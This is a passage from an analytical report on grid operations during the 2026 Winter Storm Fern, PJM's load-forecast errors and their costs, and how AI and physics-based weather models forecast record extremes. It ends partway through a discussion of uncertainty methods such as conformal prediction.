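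PJM offers the most detailed comparison with 2022. The table draws on PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026), its review of the 2022 storm, and *Winter Storm Fern* (Romero Luna, 2026), a presentation from PJM's independent market monitor. The outage figures come from different counts, so the outages listed by cause do not add up to the totals.

| PJM | December 2022 | Late January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
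| Lowest average temperature | 4°F | 6°F |
| Lowest average, adjusted for wind | −7°F | 0°F |
| Generation out | about 47,000 MW | 24,273 MW (preliminary) |
| Outages from fuel problems | about 9,500 MW | about 1,600 MW |
| Outages from equipment faults | 28,000 MW | 18,000 MW |
| Fall in Appalachian gas production | about 30% | about 5% |

Romero Luna attributes the drop in fuel outages to PJM's more cautious operation since 2022, but that is probably only part of the explanation. Early orders help only if there is gas to buy, and in 2026 the wells and processing plants kept working. PJM thinks gas producers had prepared better for winter. Wind-adjusted temperatures were also 7°F higher. Equipment faults, which early gas purchases cannot prevent, fell by only about a third.

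### Committing plants before the cold arrived

This time PJM committed gas plants in advance, largely because of how gas is traded. To secure gas for the weekend of 24 January, it had to tell plants by 9 a.m. on Friday the 23rd what it wanted from them until 10 a.m. on Tuesday. It based these commitments on load forecasts that reached almost four days ahead.

Cold can also keep a plant from starting. According to Romero Luna, about 9,000 MW of PJM's capacity cannot start reliably between 10 and 20°F, while about 4,000 MW cannot run reliably at those temperatures. The difference suggests that about 5,000 MW would be useful in such cold only if it was already running. PJM now collects the temperature limits for starting and running from plant owners every year and passes them to the control room.

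PJM did not commit gas plants in advance for the cold spell of 16–21 January, which was shorter and came when gas was easier to buy. For Fern, it also gave four days' notice that it was recalling plants from maintenance, a step it had taken too late in 2022. Since October 2025, gas plant owners have been able to report doubts about their fuel supply in PJM's scheduling system. In 2022, PJM learned of most such doubts too late.

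Other operators changed their practice too. Shortly after the day-ahead market closed, New York's operator ordered additional plants to run, because pipelines left little room for late changes (NYISO, 2026). ERCOT now holds more reserves and can bring plants online earlier. A federal rule requires operators to plan how they will serve the forecast load and keep reserves in extreme cold.

MISO assesses conditions several days ahead and uses a model of uncertainty to set its short-term reserves. Power Magazine reports that MISO aims for the 99.7th percentile of forecast risk. If the model were right, the reserve would be too small about three times in a thousand. Like SPP's error estimates, the model probably has little data from the worst storms, but it gives staff a larger margin when the forecast is more uncertain.

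Grid operators also issued warnings early. PJM issued its first cold-weather advisory for the storm on 20 January, and ERCOT told Texans on 21 January to expect high demand and possibly lower reserves.

### Load below the forecast

For the morning of 27 January, PJM forecast 147,347 MW, well above its winter record of about 143,700 MW from January 2025. Its staff had reasonably added about 2,000 MW to the record for growth in demand and another 2,000 MW because they expected it to be 2°F colder than it had been then. Instead it was 6°F warmer than forecast. Load during the storm peaked at 140,049 MW, briefly, on the 29th.

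Several forecasts were off by at least the difference between their predictions and that maximum. The later forecasts come from PA Environment Daily's *PJM Continues Cold Weather Operations, Projects Breaking Winter Peak Demand Record* (2026).

| Day | PJM's forecast peak | Date of forecast | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 147,347 MW | 22 January | at least 7,298 MW |
| 28 January | 144,400 MW | 27 January | at least 4,351 MW |
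| 29 January | 145,300 MW | 27 January | about 5,250 MW |
| 30 January | 148,000 MW | 27 January | at least 7,951 MW |

By PJM's reasoning, if 2°F of extra cold adds 2,000 MW of demand, then 6°F of unexpected warmth removes about 6,000 MW. On this crude backcast, the error in the temperature forecast would explain most of the error for the 27th, but at least 1,300 MW would remain unexplained.

Day-ahead forecasts had the same problem. *System Operations Report* (Smith and Kimmel, 2026) shows that PJM's forecast was about 7.7% too high at the peak on 27 January and 5.4% too high on the 28th. The first error was slightly larger than PJM's 7.2% underestimate on Christmas Eve 2022. Yet the average error at the daily peak for all of January was 1.87%, well within the usual target.

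School and office closures probably explain some of what temperature does not. PJM has to publish its day-ahead forecast by 1 p.m., but schools announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., a few hours before the morning peak. No single source lists the closures, and staff do not know how many megawatts each one saves. The effect is probably largest in the worst storms, when the most places close.

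On 20 January, the day after a public holiday, peak load was about 4% below the forecast, even though the weather was colder than expected. Neither warm weather nor a storm closure explains the error. PJM's *Cold Weather Operations* (2026), a review of a cold spell in December 2025, had already listed load modelling for the first cold weather of the season as a challenge. Forecasts that week were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

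Texas had a similar experience. According to ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026), clouds over northern and coastal areas kept temperatures slightly higher than forecast, so heaters ran less. Clouds slow the loss of heat from the ground, which matters most at night. Closures reduced load further, mainly during the day. ERCOT published this explanation on 28 January without saying how many megawatts each cause accounted for, so the explanation is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it.

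Not every forecast was too high. New York's highest load of the winter to that point was 24,317 MW, 117 MW above NYISO's seasonal baseline and well below its 90/10 forecast of 25,239 MW. ISO New England's *Winter 2025/2026 recap* (2026) reports a peak of 20,182 MW, slightly above its forecast for normal conditions. These are seasonal forecasts, so they are weak evidence of how well either operator predicted the next day's load.

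### What too high a forecast costs, and who pays

When PJM orders a plant to run and the market price does not cover the plant's costs, PJM pays the difference. These payments, called uplift, totaled $805 million in the ten days from 24 January. In the January 2024 storm, PJM spent $53.5 million on cautious dispatch, according to RTO Insider.

PJM charges uplift to companies that trade in its market, largely those buying power for customers, and much of it eventually reaches electricity bills. The $805 million is about $12 for each of the 65 million people in PJM's area. The money went to plant owners, but was divided quite unevenly. In northern Illinois, 51 generating units received $247 million, and the ten highest-paid units elsewhere received $272 million.

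The bad forecast caused only some of this cost. Gas was extraordinarily expensive, and PJM would have committed many of the same plants early even with a perfect load forecast because it doubted their fuel supply. Romero Luna does not separate these causes. The forecast probably also raised costs for buyers who prepared for record load by buying power a day ahead. The day-ahead price averaged $362 per megawatt-hour, while the real-time price averaged $290, although fear of plant failures could also have raised the day-ahead price.

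An overestimate of demand can also take plants out of use. PJM asked owners of oil-fired turbines with no more than 32 hours of fuel to save it for the forecast peaks, and about 5,000 MW of capacity went into emergency-only status. This would have been a sensible precaution if the forecast peaks had come, but demand did not reach the predicted record, and PJM had to use other plants while it saved the oil.

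As a rough comparison, suppose each megawatt-hour cut off costs customers $10,000. PJM's uplift would then equal the damage from cutting 5,400 MW for about 15 hours. Operators cut roughly that much power in December 2022, but for only a few hours in most places. At this invented value, the precautions cost more than a repeat of those cuts would have. The comparison leaves out deaths and the risk of a complete blackout, which are the main reasons for paying so much to avoid load shedding.

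Some of the companies paying have objected. Howland (2026), in *PJM urges FERC to dismiss Mon Power ‘fishing expedition’*, reports that the utility Monongahela Power wants to recoup $145 million in storm costs and argues that PJM may have broken its own rules with its advance scheduling. PJM asked FERC in October 2026 to dismiss the complaint.

PJM and some market participants would rather include the cost of these precautions in power prices. Romero Luna warns that this could be far more expensive. If reserve and energy prices each rose by $200, uplift would fall by $298 million, but energy would cost $5.9 billion more and reserves another $479 million. That calculation assumes the two prices rise together, and Romero Luna wants PJM to simulate the market properly before deciding. The monitor would prefer tighter rules for plants that receive capacity payments. A plant can currently receive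 those payments even if it takes 48 hours to start or cannot start below 10°F.

Nothing in PJM's explanation suggests that its staff deliberately inflated the forecast. Doing so would be a poor substitute for holding more reserve. Suppose staff expect 100,000 MW but report 103,000 MW, and colleagues take that as the best estimate and add a 5% reserve. They prepare 108,150 MW instead of 105,000 MW, and nobody has decided that the extra 3,150 MW is worth the cost. The inflated number would also make it harder to judge the model's accuracy afterwards.

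### Strong performance or a near miss?

NERC's president, James Robb, had given Congress a less reassuring account in March. In *Testimony of James B. Robb* (2026), he called Fern "a near-miss event" and listed 26 energy emergency alerts between 24 January and 3 February, two of them at level 3. He also acknowledged that the storm was less cold than forecast and that closures had reduced demand. In a "larger, longer, colder storm", the same measures might have failed.

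Robb had a reason to stress the danger, since NERC's chief was asking Congress to help speed up the building of power plants and lines. But NERC also co-wrote the review that FERC's announcement summarised as showing strong performance, and in that same announcement Robb still described the system as "close to the edge". FERC's description fits the outcome, while Robb was more concerned with how little margin was left.

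The number of alerts is an imperfect measure of spare capacity, because operators can declare an alert based on a forecast shortage. PJM issued its level 1 alert for 27 January the day before, when it expected much more load than it got. But an additional 7,300 MW of load would have used up much of PJM's spare capacity. Even without that load, there were brief reserve shortages on four days in late January, according to Smith and Kimmel.

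Some regions also came closer to failure than others. ERCOT declared no emergency alert. PJM had enough power to sell MISO up to 3,000 MW of emergency supply on 24 January and to send 400 MW to South Carolina from 31 January to 2 February. RTO Insider's *January 2026 winter storm* reports that strong wind let SPP export as much as 3,500 MW. Robb was most specific about the Carolinas, where demand was high and reserves were shrinking. "Near miss" seems a fair description of the Carolinas' situation but too strong for Texas.

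### How much the emergency orders helped

The US Department of Energy (DOE) credits the twenty emergency orders it issued during the storms with keeping the power on. Some let power plants exceed their environmental permit limits, and others made backup generators available to the grid. FERC and NERC also list the orders among the reasons for the good result.

Milder weather and closures probably gave PJM more relief than the permit waivers did, though PJM's figures allow only a partial check. The order on permit limits covered 255 units with about 39,000 MW of capacity, but only 39 units, with about 5,200 MW, exceeded their limits, for a combined 1,035 hours. Even at full output, units of that average size would have produced about 138,000 MWh in those hours, less than 0.5% of PJM's load over the ten days. They may have helped more at a few critical peaks, and some owners may have run their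 plants more freely before reaching a limit because they knew they could exceed it. Still, the most these units could supply at once was less than the 7,300 MW or more by which load fell short of PJM's forecast for the 27th.

Those waivers are separate from the department's orders to keep ageing coal plants from retiring. Newsday reports that some state and utility officials think those plants are unnecessary for emergencies and raise customers' bills.

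Better practice also deserves a substantial share of the credit. Operators had avoided load shedding in January 2025, when PJM's load was higher than during Fern and its lowest average temperature was 1°F colder. The 2026 orders and closures can't explain that earlier result. It is harder to say whether the new practices would have been enough in wind and cold like those of December 2022, because PJM has not faced both in a storm since then.

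### Why load forecasts still need work

FERC and NERC found that load forecasts in January 2025 were more accurate than in the past, according to Utility Dive. Their 2026 review still lists better load forecasting as one of three remaining needs, along with more gas infrastructure and closer coordination between the gas and electricity industries. FERC's announcement does not explain why forecasting still needs to improve, but PJM's experience suggests several reasons.

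Committing plants earlier makes operators rely on longer-range temperature forecasts, which are less certain. A 6°F error matters more if operators have already ordered plants to run and the owners have bought the gas. Closures are a separate problem because even a perfect temperature forecast would not predict them.

Demand is also changing. PJM's metered load peaked at 134,700 MW on 23 December 2022, when the average low was 5°F. On 15 December 2025 it reached 135,700 MW despite a milder average low of 11°F. The approaching holiday lowered the 2022 figure, so demand growth does not explain the whole difference. But PJM estimated that demand had grown by about 2,000 MW in the year before Fern, so even a model that perfectly fitted demand during the 2022 cold would need correcting for 2026.

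## AI weather and demand forecasts in record-breaking conditions

The forecast errors in the grid cases came from both weather forecasts and load models. Developers have applied machine learning to both, but tests on weather are more informative about unprecedented conditions because thousands of weather records are broken worldwide every year. In tests from 2025, AI weather models forecast record-breaking conditions poorly. In October 2026, two studies found that newer AI models beat the leading physics-based system on record heat, and one of the studies found the same for most record cold. Even so, AI models seem to forecast a local record well mainly when their training data contain similar events from elsewhere.

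### How the two kinds of weather model work

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into grid cells and solves equations for its motion, heat and moisture in small time steps. Those equations hold at unprecedented temperatures as well as ordinary ones.

Most AI weather models contain no such equations. Developers train them on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produced by combining observations with a physics-based model. The AI model takes in the state of the global atmosphere and predicts its state six hours later. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions are close to ERA5. For a five-day forecast, the model runs twenty times, using each prediction as the next input. This is at least 10,000 times faster than running a leading physics-based model. But most AI models still get the initial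 state of the atmosphere from a physics-based system, so they do not fully replace it.

Most of the AI weather models were trained on global ERA5 data from 1979 onward, whereas the load models in operation during the December 2022 storm mostly used three years of data from one region.

### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI model can learn to predict violent storms from weaker ones. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. They trained FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, on five versions of the weather data from 1979 to 2015, and repeated each training five times from different random starting values. They measured a storm's strength by its lowest air pressure in hectopascals (hPa);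 lower pressure means a stronger storm.

| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter of the data, but no strong storms | About the same |
| All data with tropical pressure below 988 hPa, roughly Category 3 to 5 storms | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| The same, but only in the Western Pacific | Many Western Pacific storms fell well below 970 hPa |
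| The same, but only in the North Atlantic | Many North Atlantic storms fell well below 970 hPa |

The test used 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa. One was Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds increased by 85 mph in 24 hours. The models trained without strong storms predicted that Lee would first weaken, then slowly recover to about Category 3. When forecasts started from storms already stronger than any in the training data, these models again predicted weakening. The random removal shows that the smaller amount of data did not cause these errors.

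The models trained without strong storms forecast global weather, storm tracks and weaker storms about as well as the others did, so ordinary accuracy scores would not have revealed the problem.

FourCastNet could apply what it learned from tropical cyclones in one ocean to those in another. Trained without any strong Western Pacific storms, it still forecast three of the 13 test storms there about as well as the version trained on the full dataset. Winter storms outside the tropics can have equally low pressures, but training on them did not make up for the lack of strong tropical cyclones. Winter storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw it from condensing water vapour, so pressure and wind are related differently in the two.

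In April 2024, 60 mm of rain fell around Dubai in twelve hours and flooded the city. The local maximum in the AI models' training data was 33 mm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS predicted more than 50 mm, while a third AI model, FuXi, got the timing right but predicted less than 33 mm. ECMWF's physics-based model forecast the rain well. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found many similar storms in the training data, with as much rain or more, elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. They call learning from such storms "translocation", as opposed to extrapolation from weaker local storms, and they found no evidence of extrapolation. Their evidence is less direct than in the FourCastNet experiment, because retraining GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without those storms would have cost too much.

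### Records of heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, whose final version appeared in April 2026 as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They tested GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, operational versions of both, and FuXi against HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast.

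A record was any value beyond the 1979–2017 extreme for the same place and calendar month. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land in 2020, counting each grid cell and time separately. The AI models mostly beat HRES across all weather, but HRES had smaller errors on the records at nearly all lead times, and its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead.

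The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. They underestimated the heat in heat records and the cold in cold records, and they predicted too few records. HRES's error on cold records hardly changed with the margin. Zhang and colleagues inferred that the AI models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data.

Not every event fits this pattern. In a May 2026 presentation, Zhang and colleagues cited earlier studies in which AI models forecast the 2021 North American winter storm well but did worse than HRES on that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave.

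### Why average skill says little about records

Averages hide rare misses in weather forecasts as they do in load forecasts. The 162,751 heat records were about one in 1,100 of the cases for that year. Suppose an AI model's typical error is 1.9°C on ordinary days and 5°C on records, while a physics-based model's is 2°C and 3°C. Over the whole year, the AI model still has the lower root-mean-square error, at about 1.91°C compared with 2.00°C. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found a similar pattern in typhoon tracks, with Pangu-Weather beating physics-based models overall but not on rare sudden turns.

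The tested AI models do poorly on records partly because developers trained them to minimise squared error, which leads a model to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. If the record is 40°C and tomorrow has a 60% chance of reaching 38°C, a 30% chance of 41°C and a 10% chance of 44°C, the average is 39.5°C. That forecast would be 1.5°C too low if the temperature reached 41°C and 4.5°C too low if it reached 44°C. The error grows with the margin of the record even when the forecast is based on the exact probabilities, so a growing error is weak evidence of a cap on the model's forecasts.

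The training goal does not explain the FourCastNet experiment's results, because all versions of the model had the same goal and only those trained without strong storms failed so badly.

The results also depend on the reference data. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid. For temperature records selected from ERA5, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES when errors were also measured against ERA5. HRES did best when errors were measured against ECMWF's own operational analysis. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors with every combination of references. The 2025 finding therefore looks solid for wind speeds but uncertain for heat and cold.

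### Newer models that forecast a range of outcomes

A fairer test is whether a model gives a record-breaking event a realistic probability. Forecasting centres that use physics-based models estimate this probability with an ensemble, which here means many runs of one model from slightly different starting conditions. Developers now train AI models to produce ensembles too. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same data.

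*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's ensemble for 2022, up to five days ahead. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every run in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21% for WeatherGen. On 19 July 2022, when London broke its local record, all of ECMWF's runs from 12 hours before were too cool, while the AI ensembles gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one.

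A simple statistical correction of ECMWF's ensemble reduced its miss rate to 9–16%, about the same as the AI models'. But the corrected forecasts predicted records too often, and their probabilities were less accurate than the AI models'.

Both kinds of model looked worse when compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations. Half of the station records were hotter than every AI run, and 62 to 63% were hotter than every run in ECMWF's ensemble. Some of these misses are probably unavoidable, because a grid cell's average temperature is lower than its local peaks.

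Van Velthoven and colleagues tested forecasts from four AI ensembles for the same year, up to ten days ahead, and included cold and wind. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18 to 34% better than ECMWF's ensemble on heat records. For heat at least two standard deviations beyond the old record, they scored 55 to 62% better.

That second result is weak evidence of successful extrapolation, because only 28 cases went so far beyond a record and most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. ECMWF's ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5. In those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's error was 18% larger than the ensemble's.

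The results for cold are more convincing and more relevant to the operators in the December 2022 storm. In 203 cases of cold that far beyond the record, all four AI ensembles forecast the events themselves better than ECMWF's ensemble did two days ahead, and WeatherNext 2's error score was about half of ECMWF's. The test period includes that storm, but the scores are averaged over land worldwide. Results for wind were mixed, and one small AI model did worse than ECMWF's ensemble throughout.

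These studies show which forecast to use in practice, but they do not settle whether AI models can extrapolate, because a record for one place and month may be ordinary weather elsewhere or in another season. WeatherNext 2 was also trained on data through 2021, so some of the records that Wessel and colleagues counted from a 1979–2017 baseline may not have exceeded anything in that data.

### Hurricanes in 2026

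Google DeepMind's hurricane model, WeatherNext Cyclones, has the strongest operational record. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, trained it on global weather data and an archive of nearly 5,000 observed storms. The archive helps because the global data are on a coarse grid, which understates a storm's strongest winds. In tests on 2023 and 2024, the model's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by an average of 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble. Its three-day wind forecasts were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a specialised US model.

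AI models trained only on gridded data still have that weakness. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues tested AI ensembles on 178 cyclones in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026). A DeepMind ensemble forecast storm locations better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025, but it underestimated peak winds.

The US National Hurricane Center began using DeepMind's hurricane model in its official forecasts in 2025. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, through 6 September 2026, the model's five-day track errors were up to 30% smaller than the center's own. The two were about equal on wind strength, and a method that combines several models and corrects their biases did best. These figures come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center who also appears to be a co-author of the paper on the model.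 *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October, DeepMind's model correctly predicted that Hurricane Isaias would make landfall in the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models at first pointed towards Louisiana.

WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026) reports that the eastern and central Pacific set a record for accumulated cyclone energy, which combines the strength and duration of storms. But the strongest hurricane there by pressure, Polo, ranked second to Patricia in 2015, so the archive already held a stronger storm from the same ocean. DeepMind's success is consistent with the FourCastNet experiment, because Alet and colleagues gave DeepMind's model many examples of violent storms and it did not have to extrapolate from weaker ones.

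The center has not handed forecasting over to the model either. DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell initially jumped from run to run, while the center's forecasters changed theirs gradually, accepting some loss of accuracy because people plan evacuations around them. Alet and colleagues found that adding their model to the center's usual blend of models improved track forecasts by 28% on average and wind forecasts by 6%. The blend improves because the AI model's errors often differ from those of the physics-based models. PJM's load models were too similar to offset one another's errors in this way.

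### What this means for load forecasts

Better temperature forecasts would probably have removed most of PJM's overestimate for 27 January 2026, but they would have helped less in December 2022, when the load models were wrong too.

Replacing the load model with machine learning could make matters worse. A random forest, a common method, averages past loads from similar conditions, so it can never forecast more than the highest load in its data. This is a hard cap, unlike the soft one that Zhang and colleagues suspected. In the earlier invented example, where the data stopped at 38,000 MW and the load at 5°F reached 51,500 MW, a random forest's forecast would be at least 13,500 MW (26%) too low, compared with 4,500 MW for the straight-line regression. Many neural networks extrapolate in a roughly straight line, so here they would do about as well as the regression.

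The weather results suggest that more varied training examples would help more than a more flexible formula. A load model trained on many grids, or a general time-series model pretrained on data from many sources, might learn from a colder region how demand behaves at 5°F. But the FourCastNet experiment suggests that this works only if the same cause drives demand in both regions. Data from a region that heats with gas would say little about one where backup electric heaters switch on below 20°F, just as winter storms outside the tropics did not help FourCastNet forecast hurricanes.

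Operators could use the same experimental design to test their load models, which take far less computing to retrain than weather models. They could remove the coldest days from their data, refit the model, and measure its error on those days. This would show whether the model tends to underpredict demand in cold beyond its data, and by roughly how much per degree, though it would not give the error to expect in the next record cold.

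### The 2020 lockdowns

During the pandemic lockdowns of spring 2020, electricity demand changed for reasons unrelated to the weather. Offices, schools and many factories were closed, but the weather and the calendar looked normal, so a model fitted to earlier years forecast the demand of an ordinary working day. More data on past cold or heat would not have corrected this error.

However, recent loads could correct it because the new pattern lasted for weeks. Suppose a model forecasts 30,000 MW each working day, and a lockdown cuts the actual load to 26,400 MW, making the forecast 3,600 MW too high. If the operator lowers each new forecast by half of the latest error, the overestimate falls to 1,800 MW on the second day, then to 900, 450 and, by the fifth day, 225 MW, less than 1% of the actual load. Forecasters could also learn from places that had closed earlier, such as Italy, whose national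 lockdown began about a week before France's.

A two-day storm leaves little time to correct a forecast using new observations, and the first observations can be misleading. On the morning of 23 December 2022, an automatic correction would have lowered PJM's forecast for the next day, as its staff did by hand.

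## Can a forecasting model signal that it is outside its experience?

A model that forecasts badly in unfamiliar conditions would do less harm if its forecasts came with a warning not to trust them. Statisticians can produce a warning by measuring how far tomorrow's inputs lie from past data, checking whether several models disagree, or attaching an error range to the forecast. Error ranges can also be made to widen after misses. Only the distance measure checks directly whether the conditions are new. In tests, error ranges held up fairly well in moderately extreme weather but failed badly for tropical cyclones when they were based on errors from a year in which such storms had caused far fewer outages.

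### Distance from past data

A distance check takes tomorrow's inputs, such as the forecast temperature and the type of day, and produces a single number for how unusual they are together. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) defines as

D = √[(x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of tomorrow's inputs, μ is the list of their past averages, and S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together. With only two inputs, the formula reduces to

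D² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁·z₂ + z₂²) ÷ (1 − r²)

where z₁ and z₂ are the inputs' distances from their averages, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between them.

Suppose an operator tracks the largest temperature drop in twelve hours, which averages 10°F with a standard deviation of 5°F. It also tracks the share of workplaces closed, as a measure of holidays, which averages 20% with a standard deviation of 20 points. Every holiday in its data was mild, so the correlation between the two is −0.8.

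| Day (invented example) | Temperature drop | Workplaces closed | Distance D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold front on a working day | 20°F | 0% | 2.2 |
| Mild holiday | 5°F | 60% | 2.2 |
| Cold front on a holiday | 20°F | 60% | 6.3 |

A 20°F drop and 60% closures are each two standard deviations above average, and the data include days with one or the other. Checking each input separately would find nothing unusual, but a day with both is almost three times as far from the average as a day with only one. If both inputs follow a bell curve, only about 1% of past days score above 3, so the operator could set its warning threshold at 3.

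Real load models often record a holiday only as yes or no, which works less well. With 30 holidays in three years, a "yes" is about six standard deviations from the average. If holidays and temperature drops are uncorrelated, a holiday with ordinary weather scores 6.0, and a holiday with a temperature drop three standard deviations larger than average scores only 6.7. Comparing holidays only with other holidays would help, but three years of data include only three Christmases.

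Engineers also apply distance checks to the features that a neural network computes from its inputs. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of warning methods for engineering models, points out that these checks fail if the network maps unfamiliar inputs onto familiar features. On brain recordings, *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) found that the Mahalanobis distance was the best detector of three kinds of distortion but worse than chance on a fourth. The method is also known to be weak on inputs only slightly unlike the training data. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) proposed a correction, but *COMBOOD* (2026), which tested a related method on images, still called performance on such inputs "far from satisfactory". None of these tests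 involved electricity demand, so they are better evidence of how the method can fail than of how often it would fail in demand forecasting.

A distance check would also have missed the 2020 lockdowns, when the weather and calendar looked normal. It might well have flagged PJM's forecasts in December 2022, since the temperature fell faster than PJM had ever recorded. But PJM's staff already knew the cold was unusual. They needed to know how far to raise the forecast, and a distance check doesn't measure the size or direction of the error.

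### Disagreement between models

When the forecasts of an ensemble's models spread apart, staff can take it as a warning that conditions are outside the models' experience. In principle, models fitted to the same data have to agree where there is data but can differ elsewhere.

However, the models may agree even when they are all wrong. In the earlier invented example, suppose the operator fits five straight-line models to slightly different samples of the same three winters. For the 5°F morning, they might forecast between 46,800 and 47,200 MW. Staff would see a spread of only 400 MW, but the actual load was 51,500 MW, 4,300 MW above the highest forecast. The forecasts would be close together because all five models were fitted to the same mild days and so had nearly the same slope. PJM's models had this weakness too, because they were all fitted to the same three years.

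Tangsali and colleagues note that measuring disagreement within an ensemble does not compare new inputs with the training inputs, so highly correlated members can give a narrow range around a wrong answer. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that researchers had mostly used small, simple datasets to demonstrate that disagreement can reveal unfamiliar inputs. In large-scale image recognition, disagreement detected unfamiliar images poorly.

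Comparing forecasts from different kinds of model should help. A random forest fitted to the same invented data could not forecast more than 38,000 MW for that morning, at least 9,000 MW below the straight-line forecast. Both forecasts would be too low, but staff could tell from the gap that at least one model was unreliable. This works only if the models extrapolate differently. If both subtract the same holiday reduction, their forecasts for a cold Christmas will agree.

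### Ranges built from past errors

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into a range around its next forecast. The simplest version has three steps:

1. Set aside some past days, say 99, and fit the model without them.
2. Forecast the load on those days and rank the 99 errors by size, ignoring their direction.
3. Take the 90th smallest error, say 1,800 MW, and add it to and subtract it from tomorrow's forecast.

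The range has a 90% chance of containing the actual load, because tomorrow's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the other 99. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, give the general formula. With n days set aside and a target miss rate of α,

coverage = ⌈n(1 − α)⌉ ÷ (n + 1)

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 days and a 10% miss rate, this is 90 ÷ 100.

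The guarantee holds for any model, however poor, but only if the days are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probabilities. Tomorrow therefore can't differ systematically from the rest. A record cold morning breaks this assumption. At 5°F the straight-line model would give a range of 45,200 to 48,800 MW, which misses the actual load and is no wider than the range for a mild day, so simple conformal prediction gives no warning. A refinement called conformalized quantile regression starts from a range that varies with the inputs and uses past errors to correct its width.

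Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to the average across all days. A 90% range can miss on about 36 days a year. If five of the year's days are extreme and the range misses on all of them, it can still achieve 90% coverage as long as it misses on no more than about 31 of the other 360.

*Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) tested several methods on 2022 and 2023 loads from five grids, including PJM and ERCOT. Each method produced a range that should contain the load 90% of the time. The table shows how often it did, averaged across the grids.

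| Method | All hours | Heatwaves | Cold snaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained to predict a range | 87.3% | 76.3% | 78.1% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 89.0% | 85.1% | 86.4% |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 90.1% | 88.7% | 89.1% |
| The paper's own Bayesian network | 90.4% | 89.6% | 90.1% |

These results are encouraging for ordinary extremes but provide little evidence about record-breaking ones. The paper defines a heatwave or cold snap as at least three days in the most extreme 5% for the month, and six years of training data contain many of those. The data cleaning also removed loads more than three standard deviations from a weekly median, which may have excluded some of the hours that were hardest to forecast. The paper describes Winter Storm Uri as part of its test period, although the storm falls within the months used for calibration.

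In *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment*, Golkar, Alves de Oliveira and Alipour (2026) predicted what share of homes in each US county would lose power in bad weather. They used errors from 2023 to set ranges meant to contain 90% of outcomes, then tested those ranges on 2024. The ranges covered 86.1% of all outage events but only 47.6% of those from tropical cyclones. The 2023 data contained only 448 outage records from tropical cyclones, each covering one county for six hours, compared with 1,783 in 2024, when Hurricanes Beryl, Helene and Milton struck.

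Using separate past errors for each type of hazard raised tropical cyclone coverage to 79.2% and made the ranges 11% wider on average. But Golkar and colleagues took the hazard type from reports compiled after the storms, so forecasters could not have used this correction. When they enlarged the sample with errors from the year used to fit the model, overall coverage fell to 79.1%, because a model's errors are smaller on data it was fitted to. An operator with few cold days on record would be tempted to enlarge the sample the same way.

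Forecasts of hurricane strength show a similar gap. In *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions* (2026), ranges meant to contain the actual wind speed 90% of the time did so in 91.7% of cases overall. But coverage fell below 90% for every method tested when storms strengthened rapidly, and the main method missed the largest changes in Hurricane Otis.

### Ranges that widen after a miss

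Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced, drops the assumption of exchangeability. It takes in each new result and adjusts the miss rate used to set the next range:

next rate = current rate + γ × (target rate − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the load fell outside the range and 0 if it did not, and γ sets how fast the method reacts. A lower rate means a wider range. The table shows a two-day cold spell with a target of 10% and γ = 0.03.

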